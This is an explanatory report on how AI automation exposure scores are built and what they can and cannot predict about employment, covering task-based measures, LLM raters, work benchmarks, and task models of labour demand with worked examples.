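# Jobs versus tasks: what automation exposure can and cannot say about employment

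## Jobs, tasks and the meaning of exposure

Automation exposure measures how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. Economists estimate it by going through a list of the occupation's tasks and judging what a machine could do. Policymakers then use the results to discuss how many people will have jobs, which exposure does not measure.

The worry that machines will take jobs is old. In 1589 Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because she feared for the textile trade, and in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes named the problem "technological unemployment", as Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) recounts. Today the worry is about artificial intelligence (AI), especially the large language models behind chatbots. Economists disagree about whether high exposure to these systems predicts job loss. The disagreement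 is partly about evidence, but it also comes from treating a task and a job as the same thing.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a unit of work that produces part of an output. A skill is a capability that a worker applies to tasks in return for pay. Autor (2013) stresses this distinction in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*. A job is the set of tasks that one worker does together for pay, and an occupation is a statistical category of similar jobs. The *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007), from the ILO, the United Nations agency for labour, defines an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, American statisticians classify workers by their duties, so two people with the same job title can fall into different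 occupations.

An accountant's tasks might include reconciling two sets of figures that disagree, computing the tax a client owes, and advising that client on an estate plan. The accountant's job is whatever mixture of these tasks the work involves. The occupation "accountants and auditors" covers both a tax preparer whose clients are a few dozen small shops and an internal auditor who spends the week checking a warehouse's stock against its ledger.

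For American occupations, researchers usually take their task lists from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. According to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*, it contains more than 19,000 task statements and data on 923 occupations. It links the task statements to some 2,000 more general work activities, so researchers can compare similar work across occupations. O\*NET OnLine lists 29 tasks for accountants and auditors, from processing invoices for payment to supervising audits and advising clients on employee health benefits. Individual accountants probably do only some of these tasks.

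The Department of Labor describes surveys of workers as the main source of O\*NET data, with occupational experts providing it for some occupations. O\*NET now also draws on employers' job postings and machine learning. The update log in O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* shows that task statements carry ratings of importance, relevance and frequency. Researchers have to estimate the hours each task takes. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a study of how measurement choices alter exposure figures, describes one team that asked a language model how long each task takes and another that calculated time shares from the frequency ratings. These estimates matter because half of a job's tasks can take up far more or less than half of its hours. An accountant, for example, might spend five minutes a day on invoices and four hours on audit reports.

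Autor, who has used such data for years, calls himself "at best only moderately comfortable" with them. O\*NET has one profile per occupation, which hides differences between people in the same occupation, such as a tax preparer and an auditor working in a warehouse. Profiles also become outdated as the work changes, though staff now update parts of the database every quarter.

### Exposure, automation and augmentation

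Measuring exposure requires deciding which tasks count as exposed. A team led from OpenAI first published the most widely cited scores in 2023. As Lund, Euyang and colleagues explain in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), these scores treat a task as exposed if a language model tool would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. The team then averages across the occupation's tasks, a procedure that *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) credits it with popularising.

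This kind of definition concerns what is possible, so a task can count as exposed even in an office where nobody has bought the software. It also doesn't distinguish automation, where a machine takes over a task from a worker, from augmentation, where a machine makes a worker better or faster at a task they still do. If an accountant halves the time spent on a tax return, the task passes the 50 percent test whether software has taken over the calculations or the accountant still does every step with better tools.

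One technology often both automates and augments work. In Autor's example, airport check-in machines assign seats and print boarding passes in place of gate agents, while computers also let those agents quickly find a passenger another flight. Which term fits also depends on whether one looks at a single task or the whole job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans considers a manager who no longer has to do the scheduling and so prepares better for a difficult negotiation. The scheduling has been automated, but the manager's job as a whole looks augmented.

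### An occupation of 1,000 workers

If an occupation has 1,000 workers who each work 40 hours a week, and a machine could take over half of those 40,000 hours, the occupation's exposure, measured in hours, is 50 percent. How many people will the occupation employ once the machine is on sale?

Employment falls from 1,000 to 500 if every employer installs the machine, the exposed work can be cleanly separated from the rest, customers buy the same amount as before, and the remaining workers work full time on what the machine cannot do. Some occupations may well meet these conditions. But if the service becomes cheaper and customers want twice as much of it, all 1,000 workers stay and produce double. If customers want still more, employers hire. An employer with a fixed amount of work could also keep everyone by cutting the work week to 20 hours.

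Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a hopeful outcome in May 2026, saying that if 90 percent of a job is automated, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, who starts from this remark, notes that lawyers in that position might equally have less legal work to do, so that clients need fewer of them. Both outcomes are compatible with the same 90 percent, as they are with the 50 percent in the invented occupation, so telling which is more likely requires other facts.

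One is whether employers adopt the machine, which depends on its cost. If it costs more to buy and run than the labour it saves, the employers of the 1,000 workers may never install it. Nissan used industrial robots extensively to build cars in Japan but far less in India, where wages were about a tenth as high. As Autor points out, the available technology was much the same in both countries. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) adds limited access, the cost of fitting a tool into existing systems and lack of demand as reasons why a suitable task may still be done as before.

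How the exposed hours fit with the others also matters. An average of 50 percent could mean that the machine could take over the whole working day of 500 people and not help another 500 at all, or that 1,000 people each spend half the day on exposed work. The occupation's score is the same in both cases, but the 500 fully exposed people have much more to fear than anyone in the second case. Even where everyone's day is mixed, the two kinds of work may depend on each other. An accountant who has gone through a client's books, for example, may give better advice as a result. In a passage from their book *Messy Jobs* quoted by Chicago Booth Review, Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu describe most jobs as "bundles of tasks that must be performed together". The team behind the 2023 scores acknowledged that if a breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people do most of the work in an occupation,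 its analysis "would largely be invalidated".

Demand is the third missing fact, and it varies a good deal even within one profession. Small firms that never paid for financial advice might start to do so at half the price, but a company needs only one set of annual accounts a year, however cheap they become.

A score based on a fixed list of tasks also leaves out tasks that do not exist yet, which is one reason Lund and colleagues call exposure scores "signals, not forecasts". Autor argues that new tasks usually go to people first, because people can improvise when something unfamiliar goes wrong and few machines can. Once the work follows a set procedure, it becomes a candidate for automation. In the invented occupation, somebody may have to check the machine's output or handle the cases it gets wrong, and employers may build new jobs around that work. Exposure scores are still informative,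 because the technology has little direct effect, good or bad, on an occupation with no exposed tasks. Gans, despite his caution, treats exposure as the right place to start looking.

### One occupation, the whole economy and wages

If employment in the invented occupation falls from 1,000 to 500, as the pessimists expect, the country does not necessarily have 500 fewer jobs. The people who leave may find other work, and customers who now pay less for the service can spend the savings on other things, which also employs people. Growth in one occupation does not guarantee growth in total employment either, because a cheaper service may take customers from a neighbouring trade. Applying the quick answer to each of O\*NET's 923 occupations and adding up the results gives an alarming national figure, but that figure depends on making the same assumption about every occupation.

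Five hundred workers displaced from one occupation can move to others easily enough if those occupations are hiring. But if machines take over half the hours in most occupations at about the same time, there may be far fewer jobs to move to. Evidence from a single occupation does not settle whether displaced workers would find new jobs in that case.

Gross job losses also differ from net job creation, and a headline may report either. Suppose 500 people in the invented occupation lose their jobs, employers there hire 300 others with different abilities, and the firms that build and service the machines add 250 jobs. Gross losses are 500, but the occupation has shrunk by 200 and the economy as a whole has gained 50 jobs. All of these figures are correct, but none measures how many of the 500 will be among the people hired.

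The statistics can also mislead because statisticians classify jobs by duties. An accountant whose employer moves her entirely into supervising software may change occupational category without losing her job. New kinds of work can stay for years in residual categories labelled "All Other". The American classification was last revised in 2018, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has pointed to 2028 as a likely date for the next revision.

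Wages can move in the opposite direction from employment. Gans gives the example of an accounting clerk whose routine bookkeeping is taken over by software. Fewer people are qualified to do the remaining work of handling awkward exceptions and dealing with clients, so pay may rise while the number of clerks falls. If a machine instead takes over the most expert part of a job, more people can do the rest, and employment may rise while pay falls. Autor describes a harsher possibility, in which workers whose tasks go to machines all find new work, so employment figures show no harm, but they are less productive at their new tasks. This pushes their wages down even as the economy's total output rises.

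### Where the task approach came from

Much of this way of thinking goes back to Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), who asked in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* why industries that bought computers also hired more college graduates. They treated each occupation as a mixture of routine and nonroutine tasks. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, as with calculation, record-keeping or repetitive assembly. Mopping a floor is nonroutine by this definition, though it may feel routine to the person doing it, because nobody could write down rules that would get a machine around a cluttered room. They predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks and make workers more productive in nonroutine tasks that involve analysis or dealing with people.

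To test this, they combined American employment data for 1960 to 1998 with job descriptions from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, O\*NET's predecessor. They scored the workforce's tasks on a percentile scale, with the 1960 average set at 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average for routine cognitive tasks fell by 8.7 points, while the average for nonroutine interactive tasks, such as managing and persuading, rose by 11.5. The shift was larger in industries that adopted computers faster. This is a correlation, and the job descriptions were crude. But the researchers found no significant similar link in the 1960s, before computers had spread, which makes it less likely that an older trend explains the result.

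They also found that much of the change happened inside occupations, where counting the workers in each one would not show it. In the 1976 edition of the government's career handbook, secretaries typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. In the 2000 edition, many of them trained new staff and did research on the internet. The economists estimated that changing tasks could account for 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college graduates from 1970 to 1998, and that almost half of that effect came from occupations whose names had stayed the same.

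The line they drew between routine and nonroutine work has not held up as well as the method. They listed medical diagnosis and legal writing as nonroutine because they reasoned that programmers could not spell out the rules. Language models can now do much of this work without anyone having spelled out the rules, so researchers who study exposure ask directly what a given system can do. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the answers help predict employment: the track record of exposure scores, economic models, long-run data on occupations and new work, the cases of radiology and software engineering, employment figures since 2022, and arguments about AI that could do nearly every task.

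## Exposure scores: how they are made and how well they have predicted

Researchers were scoring occupations for automation about a decade before chatbots arrived, and two of the best-known early estimates differ by a factor of five. The arithmetic behind such figures is easy, but it relies on choices that are harder to defend. A small example shows where those choices come in.

### Building a score

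A researcher lists an occupation's tasks, rates each one for how far a machine could do it or speed it up, gives each a weight, and adds up the results:

exposure = sum of (task weight × task rating)

The weights add up to one and ideally reflect how much of the working week each task takes. Many researchers allow only three ratings: 0, 0.5 and 1. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, rated all 18,796 pairings of occupation and task in O\*NET on this scale. For an invented accountant who works 40 hours a week, the calculation might look like this:

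| Task | Hours | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling accounts | 16 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Preparing tax returns | 12 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Advising clients | 8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking stock in a warehouse | 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 1.00 | | 0.55 |

The accountant's exposure is 55 percent. If the researcher had the task list but not the hours, and so gave all four tasks the same weight, the score would drop to 1.5 divided by 4, or 37.5 percent. The accountant would then no longer count as a worker with more than half their work exposed. According to Mouchel and colleagues, the widely used 2023 scores similarly give equal weight to every task that O\*NET marks as "core".

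### Occupations or individual workers

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne scored whole occupations rather than individual tasks in *The Future of Employment* (2013), the source of the claim that 47 percent of American jobs are at risk. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do the whole job in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments. The model used nine O\*NET measures of things they considered hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne classed jobs in occupations above 70 percent as high risk. They thought it might be possible to automate these jobs within a decade or two, but did not estimate how many would actually be lost.

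In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people in the same occupation do different tasks. They used an OECD survey in which workers report their tasks to estimate how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with those tasks and with other characteristics of the workers and their firms, and then predicted a probability for each worker. With Frey and Osborne's 70 percent cut-off, the share of workers at high risk averaged 9 percent across 21 OECD countries. It was also 9 percent in the United States, so the choice of countries does not explain the difference from Frey and Osborne's estimate.

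Much of the gap arises because Frey and Osborne give each occupation a single probability of automation and then apply a cut-off. If an occupation of 1,000 people has a probability of 75 percent, their method puts all 1,000 at high risk. But if a survey shows that 250 of them do work with a 90 percent probability and the other 750 do work with a 70 percent probability, the average is still 75 percent and only 250 people are above the cut-off. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks, for example, a probability of 98 percent, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 24 percent of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact.

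The lower figure better describes how jobs differ, but it isn't an independent check on the higher one. Arntz and colleagues fitted their model to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so any mistake in the original 70 judgments carries over. Their method also treats contact with other people as protection against automation, but a clerk who spends an hour a day in meetings about invoices may not need those meetings once software handles the invoices.

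### The rubric for language models

Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock produced the 2023 scores for language models, and their paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, appeared in *Science* in 2024. Human annotators and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, sorted each task into levels. E0 means no meaningful exposure. E1 means a language model in an ordinary chat window could halve the time a task takes. E2 means the chat window alone would not be enough, but software built on top of the model could halve the time.

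In the invented accountant's week, reconciling accounts would be E1 and preparing tax returns E2. The usual score counts E2 at half weight, which gives the 55 percent in the table. Counting only E1 gives 40 percent, and counting E2 in full gives 70 percent. In the 2023 version of their paper, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that around 80 percent of American workers could have at least 10 percent of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent could have at least half affected. The results depend heavily on E2. In *Science*, they reported that about 1.8 percent of jobs had more than half their tasks exposed with simple interfaces alone, compared with just over 46 percent when they included complementary software that existed or seemed likely to follow.

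Much of that software has appeared since then. Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the levels for 2026, so that E1 now covers any task an AI agent can speed up with a standard browser and office tools. Tasks that needed a custom system in 2023 may have moved from E2 to E1, so the same label can refer to different AI systems in 2023 and 2026 scores.

The scores are easy to misread because a task rated 1 counts in full even if the tool saves only half the time. If the accountant finishes both the reconciliations and the tax returns in exactly half the time, that frees 14 of the 40 hours, or 35 percent of the week, although the score is 55 percent. If the tool saves more than half the time, the share of the week freed could exceed the score.

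Eloundou and colleagues did not predict how quickly firms would adopt the technology. Besides warning about breaking jobs into tasks, they acknowledged that their annotators knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. An annotator who has never audited a warehouse may not know which part of the audit is slow.

### Changing the rater

GPT-4 made it cheap to rate thousands of tasks, and other researchers began using it as an annotator too. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tested this practice by giving the same rubric and tasks to three newer models (ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5). Average exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent, and the models agreed on as few as 57 percent of ratings. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that one model rated 3 percent of occupations as high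 risk, while another rated 51 percent that way. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower.

The three models seem to interpret the rubric differently. They belong to roughly the same generation, so technical progress can't explain this spread. Lund and colleagues report that the models disagreed most about supervisors and occupations that mix mental and physical work, and least about work that is purely physical or purely verbal. Mixed work is harder to rate because it requires more context. A language model clearly cannot lay bricks, but rating a site manager's tasks means guessing how much of "coordinating contractors" consists of writing emails.

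The choice of rater also affects estimates of how exposure changes employment. When Yin and colleagues used the different ratings, the size of the estimate for individuals varied 2.4-fold. For counties, one set of ratings produced a significant fall in employment and another an insignificant rise. Readers would therefore want to know whether a finding that exposed workers fared worse holds under a second set of ratings.

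Giving the rater evidence makes its labels more consistent. Mouchel and colleagues found that changing only the setting that controls how random a model's answers are altered more than 20 percent of labels when the model had only the task description. When they added news reports of actual AI deployments, summaries of research, and survey data on working conditions, disagreement fell below 1.6 percent and the scores moved somewhat closer to real patterns of use. Human judges and other models chose the evidence-based label in over 72 percent of the cases where the two methods differed. Consistent labels can still be wrong, however, and news reports probably cover successful deployments more than failed ones.

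Scores built by different methods disagree too. In *AI Exposure Predicts Unemployment Risk*, Morgan Frank and colleagues (2025) compared a decade of scores and found that the correlations between them were weak and sometimes negative. No single score did well at predicting which occupations had high unemployment risk. A weighted combination of several did better, explaining 29.8 percent of the variation between occupations, according to Lund and colleagues. This is the best evidence that the scores carry information about job loss, and it suggests that each contains information the others lack. But Frank and colleagues chose the weights to favour the most informative scores, which is easier to do once the outcomes are known.

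### What is worth automating, and what people use

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Maja Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated how often cost rules out automation that is technically possible. They studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and compared the cost of building and running a system with the wages it would save. In one example, a bakery has five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system that did all the checking would save around $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. They estimated that, across the economy, automation would be worth the cost for tasks accounting for only 23 percent of the wages spent on work that computer vision could do.

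This result probably doesn't transfer directly to language models. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a firm would have to adapt a vision system to its own task, whereas an office can subscribe to a general model and use it for hundreds of tasks. The bakery's comparison of costs and savings still applies wherever a model needs connecting to old databases or somebody has to check each answer.

Records of what people do with AI offer a more direct test of the ratings. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) reports that tasks Eloundou and colleagues had rated as fully feasible for a language model account for 68 percent of the use of Claude, the company's chatbot, while tasks rated as not feasible account for 3 percent. The 2023 paper estimated that fully feasible tasks were only about 15 percent of all the tasks workers do. The ratings therefore predicted, about two years ahead,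 where people would find Claude useful.

But Claude users are not typical workers. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical occupations produce 32 percent of conversations on the consumer version but hold 3.4 percent of American jobs. Food preparation workers produce 0.7 percent of conversations and hold 8.8 percent of jobs. Programming tasks tend to have high ratings, so some of the 68 percent reflects who uses Claude. A survey of workers avoids this problem because it includes people who don't use a given product. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of workers and found that exposure scores explain only part of their use of generative AI.

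Anthropic's economists also combined the 2023 ratings with usage data and found that occupations scoring higher on the combined measure had weaker official growth projections. The ratings alone did not show this link. Yin and Ogut then adjusted for the mix of occupations among Claude's users. Before the adjustment, a given rise in exposure was associated with projected growth 0.70 percentage points lower; afterward, the difference was 0.38 points. The remaining association is between two forecasts, the exposure measure and the growth projections.

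### Old forecasts and later employment

Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* argues that nobody can know whether current exposure scores are correct, because their predictions cannot yet be compared with evidence. Enough time has passed to check the predictions of older scores.

Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected the occupations that well-known writing on robots and AI had cited as vulnerable. They compared each occupation's employment growth from 2008 to 2018 with its growth from 1999 to 2009, and also looked at official projections to 2029. If the new technology marked a break with ordinary computing, these occupations should have started to do worse. The economists found little evidence of a general acceleration in job loss or of any break with earlier trends.

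It gives several reasons why forecasters may have overestimated job losses. Many left out population and economic growth, which raise demand for most kinds of work. Some also counted too many workers as at risk. For example, estimates of the threat from self-driving trucks often included all three million people in a broad category that includes drivers who also sell goods. Only 1.7 million of them are heavy truck drivers, and some of those drive cement mixers locally.

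The review is good evidence against the claim that mass displacement was already under way in the 2010s. It has less bearing on the systems of 2026, because its employment figures end before language models were in general use and the rest of its evidence is projections. Frey and Osborne had argued that the Bureau's projections lag behind technology, so they would be unlikely to accept them as a test. An occupation can also decline steadily without the decline speeding up.

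Employment can change differently in two occupations with nearly the same score. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94 percent probability of being automatable and bookkeeping clerks 98 percent. According to federal figures, the number of accountants and auditors rose from about 1.3 million in 2012 to about 1.5 million in 2022, while the number of bookkeeping clerks fell from about 1.8 million to about 1.7 million.

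Their different duties are a likely reason accountants and clerks fared differently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that software may replace accountants who mainly prepare tax filings and leave those with other duties unaffected. Clerks have fewer other duties. But even the clerks, with a score close to certainty, lost only about one job in twenty over ten years. The score is the probability that a job can be automated and gives no time frame for when that would happen.

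One pair of occupations cannot give an error rate for all 702, and Frey and Osborne have a reasonable defence. They were writing about what would become technically possible over a decade or two from 2013, which could mean as late as 2033. Language models now do accounting work that no software could do in 2018. On that reading, the forecast was early, and accountants have yet to face the technology it described. But a forecast compatible with 20 percent growth in the first ten years is of little use to a student choosing a degree.

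### Testing finished work

Researchers can also give AI some work and judge the result, instead of asking a panel or a model what AI could do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Experts then compared the AI's file with a professional's and picked the better one or called it a tie.

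In February 2026, the best model won or tied 74 percent of the time on GDPval, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9 percent in April. In September, OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch tables in *GPT-6 Astra* but included other tests of professional work. One was AutomationBench, which measures whether an AI can carry out tasks across several business applications. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent on it, compared with 18.1 percent for the previous model.

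Models have kept improving on the GDPval tasks as well. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which compares models with each other, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in November 2026, 136 points ahead of the version released two months before it. On the usual scale for such ratings, the newer model would win roughly seven in ten comparisons against the older one. The ranking doesn't include human professionals, so it can't show how the models now compare with them.

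AI systems score much lower on whole freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues built the *Remote Labor Index* (2025) from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, when the index came out, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026 the best rate had risen more than sixfold, to 16.1 percent according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), or 15.8 percent, achieved by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

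The two tests cover different kinds of work, so the gap between 85 and 16 percent cannot be read simply as the difference between doing tasks and doing a job. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the freelance projects lean heavily towards 3D models, video and sound, which current systems handle less well. The freelance projects also took people longer, 29 hours on average against 7 for the GDPval tasks. But length does not seem to be the obstacle, because the Center for AI Safety found that AI did no worse on the longer projects than on the shorter ones. Models finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

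The testers allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, while clients had paid the freelancers about $600 on average. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, a client who sent every project to the model could spend as much as $950 per acceptable result if every attempt used its full budget. Most attempts probably would not, and a client who sent only suitable projects would spend even less per acceptable result.

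Neither test covers a whole job. A worker usually has to find out what the client wants, ask questions along the way and revise the result, but in these tests the AI receives complete instructions once and hands in its files. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even an AI with near-perfect scores would change how people work without fully automating their professions. Programmers already spend less time writing code and more time delegating and checking it, and other professionals' work might shift in a similar way.

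Checking can take as much skill as the work itself. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A human evaluator could see this by opening the file. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an automated judge, the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did.

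## Economic models of automated tasks and the demand for labour

To infer changes in employment and pay from an exposure score, economists have to add assumptions about costs, prices and where displaced workers go. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) presents a model that starts from tasks, as exposure scores do, and follows the effects of automation through the whole economy. Their *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) explains a simpler version.

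### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

In the model, every product requires a range of tasks. A shirt, for example, requires design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. Either labour or capital (machines and software) does each task. Acemoglu and Restrepo arrange the tasks along a line from N − 1 to N, with the tasks that suit people best at the top end. Point I on the line marks how far automation has gone. Firms use capital for the tasks below I, where it is cheaper, and labour for the tasks above it.

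In the simplest version, where each task takes a fixed share of spending, labour's share of income is N − I. If people do 60 percent of the tasks, workers receive 60 percent of the value of what the economy produces, and the owners of machines and software receive the other 40 percent. The average wage then follows from simple arithmetic:

wage = labour's share × output per worker

If output per worker is $100,000, a labour share of 0.60 gives an average wage of $60,000.

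Suppose machines take over a tenth of the tasks people do. The point I moves up, and labour's share drops from 0.60 to 0.54. This displacement effect alone would cut the average wage from $60,000 to $54,000. But automation also has a productivity effect: it lowers costs, so output grows and firms need more people for the tasks machines can't do. Since 0.60 divided by 0.54 is about 1.11, wages rise only if output per worker grows by more than 11 percent. If it grows by 5 percent, the average wage falls to $56,700, even though the economy as a whole is richer.

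New technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines. Computers automated some office work but also created new tasks, such as designing databases and securing networks. In the model, these new tasks raise N. Because the line has a fixed length, each new task at the top replaces an old one at the bottom that a machine was doing. If new tasks restore the 0.06 that labour's share lost to automation, the share returns to 0.60 and wages rise in step with output per worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. In their model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour because they increase both labour's share and output, but how many will appear is an empirical question.

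The wage formula holds the number of workers fixed, so only wages can adjust. In practice, weaker demand for labour may mean lower wages, fewer jobs or some of both. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore work with the wage bill, which is the average wage times the number of workers. They do not model how a change in the wage bill is split between wages and jobs.

Some technical progress displaces nobody. If a factory replaces an old welding robot with a faster one, costs fall and no worker loses a task. Tools that augment workers also leave them their tasks, but do not always benefit them. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) point out in *Tasks at work* that a tool that makes people more productive at tasks they keep can lower their real wages if demand for those tasks responds little to price. Fewer hours of work are then enough to produce what customers want.

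### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that mediocre automation technologies threaten workers more than brilliant ones do. The productivity effect depends on how much money automation saves, whereas the displacement effect depends on how many tasks it takes over from workers. If a company pays its call-centre staff $10 million a year and software can handle the calls for $9.5 million, the company may well replace everyone, but it saves only $500,000 that it can pass on to customers or use to expand. If the software costs $1 million, the same workers are displaced, but the company saves $9 million, which can create more demand for other workers.

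They call technologies that displace workers but save little "so-so". Their example, from 2019, is automated customer service, which many people then considered poor. A language model that solves a caller's problem is probably a better technology in this sense. But more capable AI could still harm workers, because it can take over more tasks as well as save more on each one.

As with Nissan's robots in Japan and India, the saving is larger where workers are scarce and well paid, so the same machine can be so-so in one country and worthwhile in another. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this may be why automation appears to have had better effects on labour demand in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing rapidly, than in the United States.

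The supply of capital also affects whether automation can lower the average wage. It can if the stock of capital is fixed, as in the basic version of the 2018 model. In *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) considers an economy in which firms can obtain as many machines as they want at a constant price. In such an economy, under standard assumptions about competition and scale, any automation that saves money raises the average wage. The owners of machines earn no more per machine than before, so the savings reach workers as a group through lower prices. In the example above, firms would install enough extra machinery to raise output per worker by more than 11 percent.

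Some workers' wages can fall even when the average wage rises. In Restrepo's model, a displaced group's real wage can fall only if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and the machines that replaced them save little. If the savings are large enough, everyone's wages rise, and if people can move easily, the gains and losses spread across the workforce.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also used their model to explain why American labour demand grew more slowly after 1987. They measured changes in labour's share of income in dozens of industries and removed the part that changes in wages and capital costs could explain. They counted the remaining falls as displacement and the remaining rises as reinstatement. By this measure, displacement reduced labour demand by 0.48 percent a year from 1947 to 1987, and reinstatement raised it by almost the same amount. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose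 to 0.70 percent a year, while reinstatement fell to half that rate.

Productivity growth also slowed, from 2.4 to 1.54 percent a year. Faster displacement and slower productivity growth fit the idea that much recent automation was so-so, but Acemoglu and Restrepo offer this as only one of several possible explanations. Their method attributes to technology any change that the other factors don't explain. If firms had gained more power to raise prices or hold down wages, labour's share would also have fallen, and the method could count that fall as displacement. But the shifts against labour were larger in industries with more robots and more routine jobs, which supports their interpretation.

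### How many jobs remain in one occupation

These results concern the whole economy or broad groups of workers. A simpler calculation gives the number of jobs in a single occupation. Suppose one unit of the occupation's service originally costs 1, all of it wages. A machine then removes a fraction e of the labour needed for each unit and costs c per unit, so the new unit cost is 1 − e + c. If the price follows the cost, it falls to the same figure.

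How much more customers then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is a constant, η, the quantity grows by a factor of (1 − e + c)^(−η). Each unit needs only 1 − e times as much labour as before, so

new employment ÷ old employment = (1 − e) × (1 − e + c)^(−η)

In the invented occupation of 1,000 workers, suppose the machine halves the labour needed per unit and costs nothing (e = 0.5, c = 0). The price halves. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy four times as much, and employment doubles to 2,000. With an elasticity of 1, they buy twice as much, and employment stays at 1,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy about 1.41 times as much, and employment falls to about 707.

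When the machine is free, the break-even elasticity is 1 whether the machine removes 10 percent of the labour or 90 percent. The elasticity determines whether the occupation grows or shrinks, and a larger e, the labour that employers actually save on each unit, makes the change in employment larger. An exposure score contains no information about the elasticity and does not measure e.

Real machines cost money, and customers usually pay for more than wages. The table shows how this changes the outcome for the 1,000 workers when a machine halves the labour per unit.

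| Situation | New price | Jobs if elasticity is 0.5 | Jobs if elasticity is 1 | Jobs if elasticity is 2 | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free machine, wages are the whole price | 0.50 | 707 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Machine costs 0.20, wages are the whole price | 0.70 | 598 | 714 | 1,020 | 1.94 |
| Free machine, wages are half the price | 0.75 | 577 | 667 | 889 | 2.41 |
| Machine costs 0.45, wages are the whole price | 0.95 | 513 | 526 | 554 | 13.5 |

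A machine that costs a fifth of the old price raises the break-even elasticity to about 1.94, because the price falls by only 30 percent while each unit still loses half its labour. If wages make up only half the price and the rest pays for rent and materials, even a free machine lowers the price by only a quarter, and the break-even elasticity is about 2.4. The machine that costs 0.45 of the old price is so-so automation within one occupation. It lowers the price by 5 percent, and demand for hardly any service is responsive enough to save the jobs.

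Demand also protects jobs less as automation replaces more of the labour. If a machine costs 40 percent as much as the labour it replaces, the break-even elasticity is 1.94 when it replaces half the labour and about 3 when it replaces nine-tenths. When it replaces all of the labour, no increase in demand creates jobs in the occupation.

The formula assumes that firms pass on all of their savings to customers. If a firm with few competitors kept half the savings from a free machine, the price would fall only to 0.75, and the break-even elasticity would again be about 2.4. The formula also assumes that wages stay fixed. If demand grew enough to support 2,000 jobs but qualified people were scarce, employers would have to raise pay, part of the price cut would disappear, and employment would end up below 2,000. In a shrinking occupation, lower pay might save some jobs. Finally, the formula assumes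 that the quality of the service stays the same. Customers will buy more of a service that also becomes faster or better, and less of one that becomes worse.

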